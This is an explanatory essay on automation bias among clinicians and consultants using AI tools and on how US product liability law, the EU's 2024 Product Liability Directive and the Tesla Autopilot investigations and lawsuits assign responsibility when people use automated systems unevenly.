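Second opinions are useful because two people seldom make the same mistakes. Suppose two doctors each miss 20% of cancers, independently. Both will miss the same cancer only 4% of the time. If both accept whatever an AI tells them, and the AI misses 10%, each doctor misses half as many cancers as before, but the pair misses 10% instead of 4%. In practice the gap would be smaller, because some cancers are hard for everyone to see.

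Researchers have planted errors to test how far clinicians follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels on brain scans and the AI sometimes marked a harmless feature. The last two columns show how often readers called such scans unremarkable.

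| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Brain scans called unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans called unremarkable, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

When the AI was right about the mammograms, the three groups' average scores were within 3 points of one another. When it was wrong, they were up to 26 points apart. An auditor who watched the readers only when the AI was right would have found them consistent and concluded that experience made no difference. The inconsistency arose because some readers correctly rejected the AI's wrong advice.

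The brain scans show a similar pattern. The three groups of readers agreed almost perfectly without the AI, and its false findings made them disagree. The most experienced readers were right not to follow the tool in those cases, so a manager should have asked the other readers why they did.

These experiments exaggerate the danger in some ways. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the mammogram suggestions came from a simulated system, so the results can't be applied directly to practice. Dratsch and colleagues also compared readings of different mammograms, and the ones with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read.

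A later experiment compared advice alone with advice accompanied by an explanation. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that a team led by Filippo Pesapane, of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, had six radiologists read 200 mammograms, with 30% of the AI's recommendations secretly shifted by one category. When the radiologists saw the altered advice before deciding, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they saw it afterward, they abandoned a correct first impression in 33.9%. Both figures fell by about half when heatmaps showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI. The heatmaps came in the last of three rounds, so practice may explain part of the improvement, and six readers are too few to show much about the effect of experience.

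Real AI errors can have different effects from planted ones. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten British mammogram readers who caught far fewer of the cancers that a commercial AI had missed did better with the AI on healthy breasts that it had wrongly marked. They correctly cleared 39% of these with the AI and 21% without it. They had a median of 14 years' experience, which may be why false marks didn't mislead them as they misled the novices with the brain scans. Readers can also examine a false mark and reject it, but they have no mark to check when the AI misses a cancer. A similar problem arose in the selective prediction experiment, where clinicians undertreated patients after the AI withheld its advice.

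A reader can also resist the AI in one decision and follow it in the next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw wrong risk estimates from an LLM. In 19.4% of the cases where they still chose the right category, they changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate, a change that checking only the categories would have missed.

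Clinicians can still benefit from AI. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists who read mammograms from 150 women were more accurate on average with an AI than without it. Most of the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues would have done better by copying the AI. Ideally, people would follow a good tool most of the time and depart from it when it is wrong.

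In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight pathologists grade 115 slides of throat tissue, once with an AI and once without. Agreement between the pathologists rose from 0.616 without the AI to 0.736 with it, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The slides included 39 invasive cancers, so the eight pathologists made 312 readings of cancers each time. The published rates imply that they missed the cancer in about 54 of those readings without the AI and 35 with it. The AI missed six of the cancers, so if they had all copied it, they would have missed the cancer in 48 readings.

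The pathologists benefited from the AI and also from overruling it. In 19 of the 35 missed readings, a pathologist had repeated one of the AI's six errors. The AI had shown a low confidence score on all six slides, but the less experienced pathologists tended to follow it anyway. In most of the other 16, the AI had correctly identified cancer and the pathologist overruled it with a less serious diagnosis.

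### Tools without a correct use

Researchers can deliberately make a mammogram tool give a wrong answer because the task has a right one. The tool's maker also specifies who should use it, for which patients and at what point. A committee can therefore compare how people use such a narrow tool with its specified correct use, but a general-purpose chatbot has no comparable specification.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) provides field evidence on how management consultants use AI. The title refers to the idea that AI does some tasks well and fails at others that look about as hard. According to NAB Amplify, which described an earlier version of the research, the consultants produced better work with AI on suitable tasks, but their work also became more alike. A client who asks ten consultants for ideas about a new product may get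 less from ten good versions of the same idea than from a more varied set. For such work, greater uniformity is a drawback even if nobody makes a mistake.

The experiment with 244 consultants that Candelon and colleagues described comes from a later Harvard Business School working paper by Steven Randazzo and colleagues. According to Fortune (2026), the consultants who kept control of the analysis named the right brand most often, and they used the AI to map the problem, look up methods and polish their own writing. This group and the consultants who worked in constant exchange with the model wrote the most persuasive memos. Those who handed over the whole job finished fastest but learned little about the field or AI.

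The best style depends on whether the firm wants accuracy, persuasion, speed or better-trained staff. The differences were unwarranted when the consultants were choosing which brand to back, because they all had the same case and evidence. But a consultant has good reason to delegate a routine email and keep control of a major recommendation. The experiment can't show that keeping control caused the better answers, because the consultants chose their own styles and the stronger ones may have preferred to do their own thinking.

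Makers of general-purpose tools can argue that differences in how people use a tool are not evidence about its design. Inconsistent use reflects badly on a tool only if there is a correct use to compare it with, and a chatbot has none. People also use pencils differently, and this isn't considered a flaw in the pencil.

The argument works for differences in style. People will develop many working styles with good and bad chatbots alike, so the ratio in the odds calculation is close to 1 and the committee learns almost nothing. The argument doesn't work for differences in results on a task that has a right answer. For example, the correct response to a sudden severe headache with a stiff neck is to seek emergency care, even if there is no correct way to use the chatbot. When people bring such a problem to the same chatbot and leave with opposite plans, the difference in their results is evidence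 about the chatbot, the users or both, whatever the maker said the tool was for.

Critics of the makers go further and say that leaving the use unspecified is itself a design choice, because the maker could have added something to the empty box. In an article on the consultants, MIT Sloan suggests that companies consider interfaces that show how uncertain the AI is, or that ask people a few questions before the conversation starts. Since an empty box predictably leads to many kinds of use, the maker can't attribute the variety to users alone.

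Leaving a chatbot open-ended is a design choice, but it can be a good one, since a nurse with an unusual question may find that only an open tool can help. To count the openness as a fault, a critic has to name a task that many people bring to the chatbot, show that their results vary in ways that matter, and describe a change that would help them without getting in the way of everyone else. Questions about medical symptoms meet all three conditions. The change would be for the chatbot to ask follow-up questions only when people describe symptoms, which wouldn't affect other users. For brainstorming, it would be hard to show even that the differences in results matter.

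An employer can also specify what a tool is for when its maker has not. Suppose a hospital gives nurses a general-purpose chatbot for drafting discharge letters and tells them what to check before sending one. Its safety committee can then judge each nurse's use against those instructions and ask whether departures from them help patients. If the hospital doesn't say what the chatbot is for, each nurse has to decide that alone, and the committee has no agreed use to judge them against.

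## How does product law treat foreseeable misuse and warnings?

A court hearing an injured patient's claim can judge a tool even if nobody specified a use for it. In product cases, judges and juries ask how the maker could have expected people to use the product, including the mistakes they might make, and what the maker could reasonably have done about the danger. Carelessness by some users therefore doesn't clear the maker, and predictable carelessness may count against it.

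Most American product law comes from state courts. Many of them draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. The Restatement isn't binding until a court adopts it, and its rules cover harm from an AI tool only if the court treats the tool as a product, which American courts have not always done with software.

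### Defects in the copy, the design and the warning

Section 2 of the Restatement covers manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that a product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design. A corrupted copy of a program would be an example. A design defect is present in every copy. To prove one, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. To prove a failure to warn, the claimant must show the same things about better instructions or warnings.

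The article *Restatement Third, Torts* describes the alternative design requirement as by far the most controversial provision. Under it, a claimant can't win just by criticizing the product, and usually has to pay an expert to show what the maker should have built instead. Most states now require something like it, though some still judge a product by the safety an ordinary consumer would expect.

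Juries decide whether an alternative was reasonable by weighing risk against utility. They can consider how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was, what warnings came with the product, what consumers expected, and how the alternative would have affected the product's cost and usefulness. The result can depend on whose behavior the jury considers. One example is the higher-threshold version of the invented sepsis alert, which catches one fewer of every ten infected patients but raises about half as many false alarms.

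| Infected patients treated promptly | Current alert | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| If doctors act on every alert, as the manual tells them to | 9 | 8 |
| If doctors act on half of the current alerts and three quarters of the rarer ones | 4.5 | 6 |

The maker would cite the first row to argue that its design is the safer one, while a lawyer for a patient whose alert went unread would cite the second.

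### The tire with a warning label

The Texas Supreme Court considered a similar dispute between a tire maker and an injured mechanic in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez was inflating a 16-inch truck tire on a 16.5-inch rim when the tire exploded and the wheel struck his head. A label on the tire, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air, warned users never to combine those sizes or lean over the tire. Martinez had seen the label, but he believed the sizes matched because another 16-inch tire had just come off the same rim.

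Martinez's lawyers accepted that the warning was adequate but challenged the design of the bead, the bundle of steel wire that holds a tire to its rim. They argued that a bead wound from a single thicker wire would not have broken. One of Goodrich's experts testified that when tire and rim were mismatched, the existing bead might break at 60 pounds per square inch, while the alternative would hold until at least 130. Competitors had used the stronger bead since 1977. Goodrich adopted it for some of its tires in 1991, a year after it made the one that injured Martinez.

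Goodrich argued that the tire was safe for anyone who followed the label, but the jury found the company fully responsible. It set compensation at $5.5 million, before a deduction for what the rim's makers had already paid. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict by five votes to four.

The rim or Martinez's employer might also have been at fault. The rim's size was in small letters on its inner side, where dirt hid them, but the jury found that the rim was not defective. Witnesses disagreed about whether the employer had provided a working machine to hold the tire down. Martinez and a co-worker both testified that everyone in the shop inflated tires this way, so an investigator who asked whether a colleague would have done the same would probably have excused Martinez.

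### May a maker assume that people read warnings?

Goodrich relied on comment j of the previous Restatement, published in 1965. Under that comment, a seller who gives a warning may assume that people will read and heed it, and a product that is safe when they do is not defective. A court that applied comment j to the sepsis alert would never get to the second row of the table, and it wouldn't matter how many doctors ignored the manual.

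The 1998 Restatement rejects comment j as "unfortunate language". Under its own comment l, a maker who can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so, and may not rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place. Users may never get the warning, may be inattentive, or may have too little reason to comply. If no reasonable safer design exists, an adequate warning is normally enough. The FDA ranks a maker's remedies in a similar order.

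The drafters illustrate the point with a worker who loses his balance while jumping onto the step of a garbage truck. The compactor severs his foot, even though the truck carries a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. The warning could not have kept him from losing his balance, but a guard over the blade might have saved his foot.

The majority in Texas adopted this approach, observing that people quite commonly fail to follow basic instructions. A jury may still decide that a good label made a product reasonably safe, but the label doesn't settle the question before the jury considers it.

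In his dissent, Justice Nathan Hecht agreed that comment j was wrong and comment l was about right, but he thought the majority had misread comment l. He considered "significant residuum" the key words and saw no sign of one, since only one other person had ever claimed an injury from a tire with this kind of label. He also argued that the stronger bead would not have removed the danger, because a mechanic could keep pumping until it broke too, and that careful users pay through higher prices when careless ones collect damages.

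Hecht's reading is the more generous to makers, but it would help few makers of AI tools whose users diverge widely from the instructions. A record of use measures fairly directly the risk that remains after the warning. If doctors leave half of the alerts unread although the manual says to read them all, the remaining risk is large under any reading. A maker whose instructions nearly everyone follows could use the same kind of record in its defense.

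Part of comment j survives, and it helps injured people. A patient who sues over a missing warning has to show that an adequate one would have made a difference. Texas courts presume that the person would have heeded it, unless the maker produces evidence to the contrary. A usage log may be such evidence. The senior doctor on the hypothetical ward closes every pop-up unread, so he or she would probably have closed a better-worded one unread too. The log that supports the patient's claim about the design can therefore defeat the claim about the warning.

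Claims about warnings are also easy to make, because a lawyer can always think of another sentence that the maker should have added. James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the professors who drafted the 1998 Restatement, now want claimants to propose a "reasonable alternative warning", according to the legal review site Jotwell. This would be less of a burden for software, since a maker or an expert can show two versions of a message to different users and count how many respond to each.

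At the other extreme, some warnings are too general to inform anyone. The law professor Richard Ausness explains that American manufacturers have no duty to warn about hazards the average consumer should already know. The risk that an AI system will sometimes make mistakes may soon be such a hazard, if it isn't already. But a doctor on the first day of using this sepsis alert would not know that it is wrong eleven times out of twelve.

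### Misuse and shared fault

In *Uniroyal v. Martinez* (1996), the Texas Supreme Court recorded that Goodrich's lawyer had called mounting a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim "an obvious misuse" at oral argument. It was, but the industry had known for decades that people did it. Trade association minutes from 1972 mention reports of the mismatch, and in 1976 the testing department of one of the companies that later formed Goodrich deliberately burst a tire mounted this way. Its stated purpose was to develop evidence for lawsuits about broken beads.

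Misuse helps a maker's defense most when the maker could not have foreseen it, because a design defect under section 2 requires a foreseeable risk. Foreseeable misuse may still defeat the claim if guarding against it would have cost too much or made the product worse for other people. The test resembles the engineers' "abnormal use", but courts don't ask whether the user broke a rule on purpose, and a deliberate shortcut is easy to foresee when thousands of people take it.

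The maker of an ordinary product may learn about misuse only from complaints and lawsuits, but the maker of a connected AI tool can often watch it happen. If the vendor's logs show for six months that doctors close 40% of alerts within a second, the vendor will have trouble arguing that it expected them to read every one. The logs would not record that the night nurse plans rounds by the list of scores, so a maker that had never heard of the practice would have a better defense if it led to harm.

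Even when the product is defective, the injured person's own fault may reduce the damages. The rules vary because the 1998 Restatement largely leaves them to each state. Suppose a jury sets the damages from a chatbot's bad medical advice at $1 million and finds the user 30% responsible for ignoring obvious symptoms. In most states the user would get $700,000. If the user were 60% responsible, some states would award $400,000 and many would award nothing, because they bar claimants who are mostly to blame.

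In a hospital, the person who used the tool badly is usually not the person who was hurt. A patient with untreated sepsis did nothing wrong, so the damages aren't reduced, but the doctor's fault can change who pays them. Many states make each defendant pay only its own share, at least in some cases. If a jury awarded $1 million and put 40% of the blame on the maker and 60% on the hospital, the patient would have to collect $400,000 from the maker and $600,000 from the hospital. The maker therefore has a strong reason to use the tool's log to show that other doctors on the ward read the alert, which makes the one who didn't look negligent. The patient's lawyer would use the same log to show how many doctors didn't read it.

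### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

Under the learned intermediary rule, makers of prescription drugs and medical devices can usually satisfy their duty to warn by informing the doctor. The reasoning is that the doctor knows the patient, understands the risks and decides whether to prescribe, while the maker has no practical way to advise each patient. Under the 1998 Restatement, the maker must warn the patient directly if it has reason to know that no health professional will be in a position to reduce the risk, as can happen at a mass vaccination clinic. New Jersey's highest court added an exception in 1999 for drugs that companies advertise to consumers.

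The rule can end a case early because a missing warning caused no harm if the doctor already knew about the danger, regardless of what the patient knew. The senior doctor knows that most sepsis alerts are false, so a patient would have little basis for claiming that the maker should have warned about it.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the rule suits medical AI. Those who doubt it point out that a doctor can read on a drug's label which patients are at risk and check whether this patient is one of them. A warning that a classifier is wrong in 8% of cases doesn't identify which cases. The doctor also may not have chosen the tool, since a hospital can switch on an alert for every ward. And doctors may not reliably protect patients from the tool's errors, because they sometimes give up a correct answer when a model's output contradicts it.

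On the other side, a feverish patient in an emergency department is poorly placed to take in a warning, and doctors often have information that the tool lacks. Scholars who would keep the rule also worry that, without it, makers would give patients too many disclaimers and doctors would feel less responsible for checking.

The better answer probably depends on what the warning is about. Health Education England's example of the prostate cancer tool shows the rule working well. If the maker knows which medication misleads the tool, a one-line warning lets clinicians discount the prediction for patients taking it, and the patients don't need to be told. A warning that merely tells doctors to use their own judgment gives them nothing to act on. Some scholars would also treat the hospital as an intermediary, because it can test a tool on hundreds of its own patients and a single doctor can't.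 Such testing suits a safety committee better than a busy doctor. None of this helps with a chatbot that people use at home, where there is no doctor to warn.

The learned intermediary rule concerns warnings and doesn't excuse a bad design. Under the 1998 Restatement's separate and very lenient design test for prescription products, a drug or device is defective in design only if reasonable, well-informed health providers would not prescribe it for any class of patients. Few courts have adopted this test. A court that did would probably find the sepsis alert's design not defective, because some ward could use it well.

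### What may a jury hear about other users?

In *Martinez*, the jury heard that Goodrich had faced 34 other lawsuits over mismatched tires. Goodrich objected that in 33 of them the tires had carried no picture warning. The Texas Supreme Court allowed the evidence because earlier accidents need only be reasonably similar, and all 34 involved a 16-inch Goodrich tire with the same kind of bead mounted on a larger rim. The court held that the missing labels affected how much weight the jury should give the evidence. Justice Hecht, dissenting, objected that nobody had proved the claims were valid and that some were undisputedly invalid.

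American courts generally require this kind of similarity before a jury may hear about other accidents. They require more of it to prove that the product is dangerous than to show only that the maker had notice of a problem. A judge may also exclude evidence that is more likely to mislead the jury than to inform it.

Makers like to offer the opposite evidence, that nobody else got hurt. Courts are wary of this because accidents may have gone unreported. In *Jones v. Pak-Mor* (1985), a case about a garbage truck, Arizona's highest court said that a maker may use such evidence if it can show that it would probably have known about any accidents. Hecht's argument in *Martinez* also depended on how many tires of each kind were sold. There were 33 claims about unlabeled tires and two about labeled ones, counting Martinez's own. If Goodrich had sold 16 or 17 times as many unlabeled tires as labeled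 ones, the rate of claims would have been about the same for both. The opinions say only that there were "thousands" of labeled tires.

A lack of reported harm is even harder to interpret when the product is an AI alert. A tire's involvement is obvious when it explodes, but if a patient dies of sepsis after a doctor closes a pop-up, the death looks like any other sepsis death unless someone checks the log. Even then, the log may not have recorded the event, as Penda Health found after an infant died.

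A record of divergent use is a different kind of evidence, since it mostly consists of acts that harmed nobody. A patient's lawyer could still offer it to show that ignoring the alert was foreseeable and that the maker had notice. The judge would want to know whether the other users had the same software version, the same threshold and similar patients. That may be hard to establish if the maker updates the product every month.

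The maker could fairly object if the jury saw only the highest and lowest scores among the clinicians, because chance and differences between patients can produce much of that gap. Even if the spread is corrected for these effects, a claimant in a state that follows the Restatement must also show an alternative design that would have led more people to use the tool well, or at least led this doctor to read this alert.

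### The redesign that juries seldom hear about

A design change the maker adopted after the accident may be the most persuasive evidence of a better design. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, claimants in federal courts can't use such a change to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. They can use it for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or showing that the change was feasible if the maker denies it, so makers tend not to deny feasibility.

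The old justification for the rule is that people who fix something after an accident aren't admitting that it was defective before, since they may have learned from the accident. The practical one is that makers might put off repairs if every repair could be used as evidence at trial.

At the time of *Martinez*, Texas allowed evidence of later measures in strict liability cases, though it has since brought its rule into line with the federal one. The jury therefore heard that Goodrich had changed the bead in another line of tires. Goodrich objected that it had not made the change for safety reasons and that the other tires were a different type. The court replied that separate evidence supported the stronger bead, because since 1982 General Tire had used it in tires of the same type as the one at issue.

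For AI tools, the federal rule can exclude unusually good evidence. In the invented hospital where doctors carry tablets, the share of alerts they followed rose from 41% to 75% when the maker released a version that ran on tablets. If a patient died before the release, the family's lawyer in a federal court generally couldn't show the jury that update to prove the defect. But the rule is meant to keep makers from delaying safety fixes, and that reason is also strongest here, because a software update is cheap and protects every user at once.

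The family could still use other evidence. Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the injury, so it would not bar the maker's earlier tests of a tablet version or an update released before the death that the hospital had failed to install. Most federal appeals courts also don't apply the rule to steps taken by someone other than the defendant. In those courts, it would not bar evidence of a competitor's tablet version or, if the maker is the only defendant, of the hospital's decision to retrain its staff after the death. The maker might want the jury to hear about the retraining.

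### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and expressly includes software among the products for which makers are liable without proof of carelessness, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The new rules cover products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which would have left products released on December 9 under neither directive. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May.

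Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to propose an alternative design, although expert evidence of one would presumably still help persuade a judge. Courts must take all circumstances into account, including the instructions, the needs of the intended users and the product's reasonably foreseeable use.

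In the Directive's preamble, the European Union (2024) extends foreseeable use to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A tired doctor overlooking a pop-up fits that description fairly well. Under the preamble, warnings also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. This is a stricter version of comment l. The Directive's articles contain no learned intermediary rule, though a court could presumably consider a warning to doctors as part of the product's presentation.

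If a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, courts must also consider whether it failed to do so. Lawmakers give the example of a smoke alarm. A sepsis alert is the same sort of product, and one could argue that an alarm people have learned to ignore fails at its purpose even when it goes off.

The Directive also treats the user's mistakes differently from the law in many American states. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the maker remains liable to the victim for all of it. In the earlier example, the patient could claim the full $1 million from the maker, which could then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the maker's liability. A maker sued by a patient would therefore gain much less by blaming the doctor than it would in those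 states.

Under the Directive, anyone who develops a product for their own use counts as a manufacturer, and so does anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. A hospital that built its own alert could be covered, since lawmakers mention products made for publicly funded services. A hospital that only bought an alert and trained its staff badly would not be covered, although a patient could still sue it for negligence.

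Claimants must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several presumptions help them, all of which the maker may rebut:

- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product is defective. Usage logs would be an obvious request.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of damage, or malfunctions obviously in foreseeable use.
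- Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical for such a defect.
- If scientific or technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, it is enough to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

The last of these could matter most for AI. Lawmakers name machine learning as a source of complexity, and they say claimants don't have to explain how an AI system's inner workings make their case hard to prove. They also note that national courts often demand a high degree of probability. Evidence from patterns of use would seldom meet that standard. In the opening example of 200 tools, divergence raised the probability of a bad design from 50% to either 60% or 90%, depending on how often good tools also produced it. A German or Austrian judge who wanted near certainty might find even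 90% too low. If "likely" means more probable than not, 60% would be enough, though a judge may well ask for the basis of the 50% starting figure.

The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on these presumptions, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. At the Forum's March 2026 meeting, business leaders and lawyers warned that countries might apply them differently.

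European law gives a later redesign no special protection. A product isn't defective for the sole reason that a better one, or an update, came out before or after it. The word "sole" suggests that a court may weigh an update along with other evidence. The family of the patient in the tablet hospital could show a European judge the jump from 41% to 75%, but would also need other evidence, such as proof that the maker had known about the tablets.

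A maker is also liable for defects that arise after the sale through software or updates under its control. If an update doubled the number of false alarms and doctors stopped reading the alert, the maker could not defend itself by showing that the version it first sold was sound.

All this depends on national law, because a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country has enacted it. The deadline is December 9, 2026. The lawyer Lisa Baird (2026) reported in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and that twelve other countries had drafts. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8 and that the law appeared in the official gazette on October 27. Austria's justice ministry had only a draft, and as of December 4 the government had not sent a bill to parliament. Until parliament passes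 one, an Austrian patient would have to sue under a 1988 law, while a patient in Germany could rely on the new presumptions for the same software. Austrian courts must interpret the 1988 law in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows.

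## How have courts and regulators assigned responsibility for uneven use of automated systems?

No court has yet applied the European Union's new product liability rules, but American regulators and juries have had to decide who is responsible when people use the same automated system differently, most fully in the case of Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. Many drivers did so, but others stopped paying attention, and some of them hit vehicles that had been in plain view for several seconds.

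### Crashes that an attentive driver could have avoided

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating after Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles. Its closing report, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (April 2024), covers 956 reported crashes. The investigators set aside 489 of them, mostly because there was too little data, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off. In 211 of the other 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car lost traction, for example on a wet road. In 111, the driver had switched off the automatic steering by moving the wheel, apparently without noticing, while the speed control stayed on.

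For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. A car at 70 miles per hour travels more than 500 feet in five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents with usable records of the driver's response, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

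These figures alone are weak evidence against the design. Inattentive drivers are more likely to crash, so many would appear in the crash files of even an excellent system. NHTSA had no count of the drivers who stayed alert and no reliable crash rate. Tesla's cars generally report a crash automatically only if it sets off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of US crashes reported to the police.

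Other findings are better evidence against the design. The drivers who crashed had passed Tesla's attention checks, which at the time relied mainly on force applied to the steering wheel, so the checks missed people who weren't watching the road. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with similar systems from other makers and called Tesla an "industry outlier". If a driver steered a little by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which can discourage people from taking part in the driving. The other systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed. Rival makers also chose names with words such as "assist" or "team", while "Autopilot" suggests that the driver isn't in control.

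The odds calculation requires some idea of how people behave with a better design, and the comparison with rivals comes closest to providing it. But it compares features and crash circumstances, and NHTSA deliberately did not base its case on crash rates.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did a lot of the driving but little to keep the driver engaged, and that this mismatch led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which such misuse apparently played a role. By calling this misuse, NHTSA accepted that the drivers had done something wrong. But it was deciding whether the cars had a safety defect, and for that purpose a predictable mistake by the driver counts against the maker.

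Tesla could reasonably point out that its instructions told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and that 211 frontal crashes among about two million cars is roughly one for every 10,000 cars over more than five years. Even allowing for unreported crashes, most owners evidently used Autopilot without a crash of this kind. Tesla also publishes figures in which its cars go further between crashes with Autopilot on than with it off, but those figures typically count only crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and people mostly use Autopilot on highways, where crashes are rarer anyway. Most owners' success also doesn't answer NHTSA's point that rivals had found ways to keep drivers more involved.

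### The recall

On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars by sending them a software update. Tesla said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis, but conceded in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the changes Tesla made. On two models, Tesla enlarged the warnings and moved them closer to the driver's line of sight. Autopilot began monitoring drivers more closely just after they switched it on and when they approached traffic lights and stop signs away from highways. Tesla also offered a setting under which accidentally moving the wheel turns off the speed control along with the steering, so that the car slows noticeably and the driver realizes what has happened. Drivers lost Autopilot for a week if it repeatedly detected that they weren't paying attention.

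The suspension is unusual because it depends on each user's record. Most design changes, such as a higher threshold for the sepsis alert, affect careful and careless users alike. A suspension doesn't affect careful drivers, but it also does nothing about careless drivers the system hasn't detected yet.

### Did the fix work?

NHTSA closed the first investigation and, on the same day, opened another into whether the recall had been adequate. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports that cars with the update were still crashing. The table uses the agency's counts.

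| Kind of crash | Before the recall (2018 to August 2023) | With the update installed (to spring 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 9 |
| Car lost its grip | 145 | 6 |
| Driver switched off the steering unawares | 111 | 5 |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The mix of crashes is almost identical in the two columns, which would happen if the update did nothing or if it reduced all three kinds by the same proportion. The totals are also inconclusive. NHTSA counted 216 such crashes in roughly the year to August 2023, about 18 a month, and 20 later ones, about five a month. But the later count was preliminary and covered only cars that already had the update. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla how many miles people had driven on Autopilot with and without the update, which would allow a proper comparison.

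When testers at NHTSA's own research center covered the camera inside the car, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. NHTSA also objected that the setting to prevent accidental switch-offs was not the default in cars already on the road. Owners had to find it in a menu, and they could turn it off again, even while driving. The owners who turn it on are probably not the ones who most need it.

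By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is almost 99%, but the figure doesn't measure how many drivers now watch the road.

### A jury divides the fault

A regulator can ask only whether the cars are defective, but a Florida jury must also decide each party's share of the fault. *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, an article from Electrek, a trade site openly critical of Tesla, summarizes the main case, Benavides v. Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped a phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

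In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

Tesla argued that McGee had admitted fault from the start. McGee was speeding with a foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and Tesla said that no car made in 2019 would have prevented the crash. This argument is strong, because a car without driver assistance would also have hit the Chevrolet if its driver had pressed the accelerator while searching for a phone.

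The victims' lawyers answered that Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways without cross traffic but let people use it on any road, while its chief executive, Elon Musk, told the public that it drove better than humans. McGee testified that he believed the car would brake for an obstacle, according to the financial research site Fintool. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what McGee would have done in a different car, since a driver who doesn't expect the car to brake may wait until the next stop to pick up a dropped phone.

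Safety investigators tend to ask whether the individual or the system was at fault, but a jury that assigns percentages can divide fault between them. Although the victims bore none of the fault, Tesla owed them only its third of the ordinary damages. Under the new European rules, it would owe them the full $129 million and could then try to recover McGee's share.

In April 2023, before the Miami verdict, a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose car had swerved into a median on a city street. Jurors told Reuters afterward that Tesla had warned drivers clearly and that distraction was to blame. That October, another California jury found for Tesla in a case over a fatal crash. The Miami jury saw more evidence of how Tesla had marketed the system, which may explain why it reached a different result.

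### The appeal

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the Miami verdict on February 20, 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

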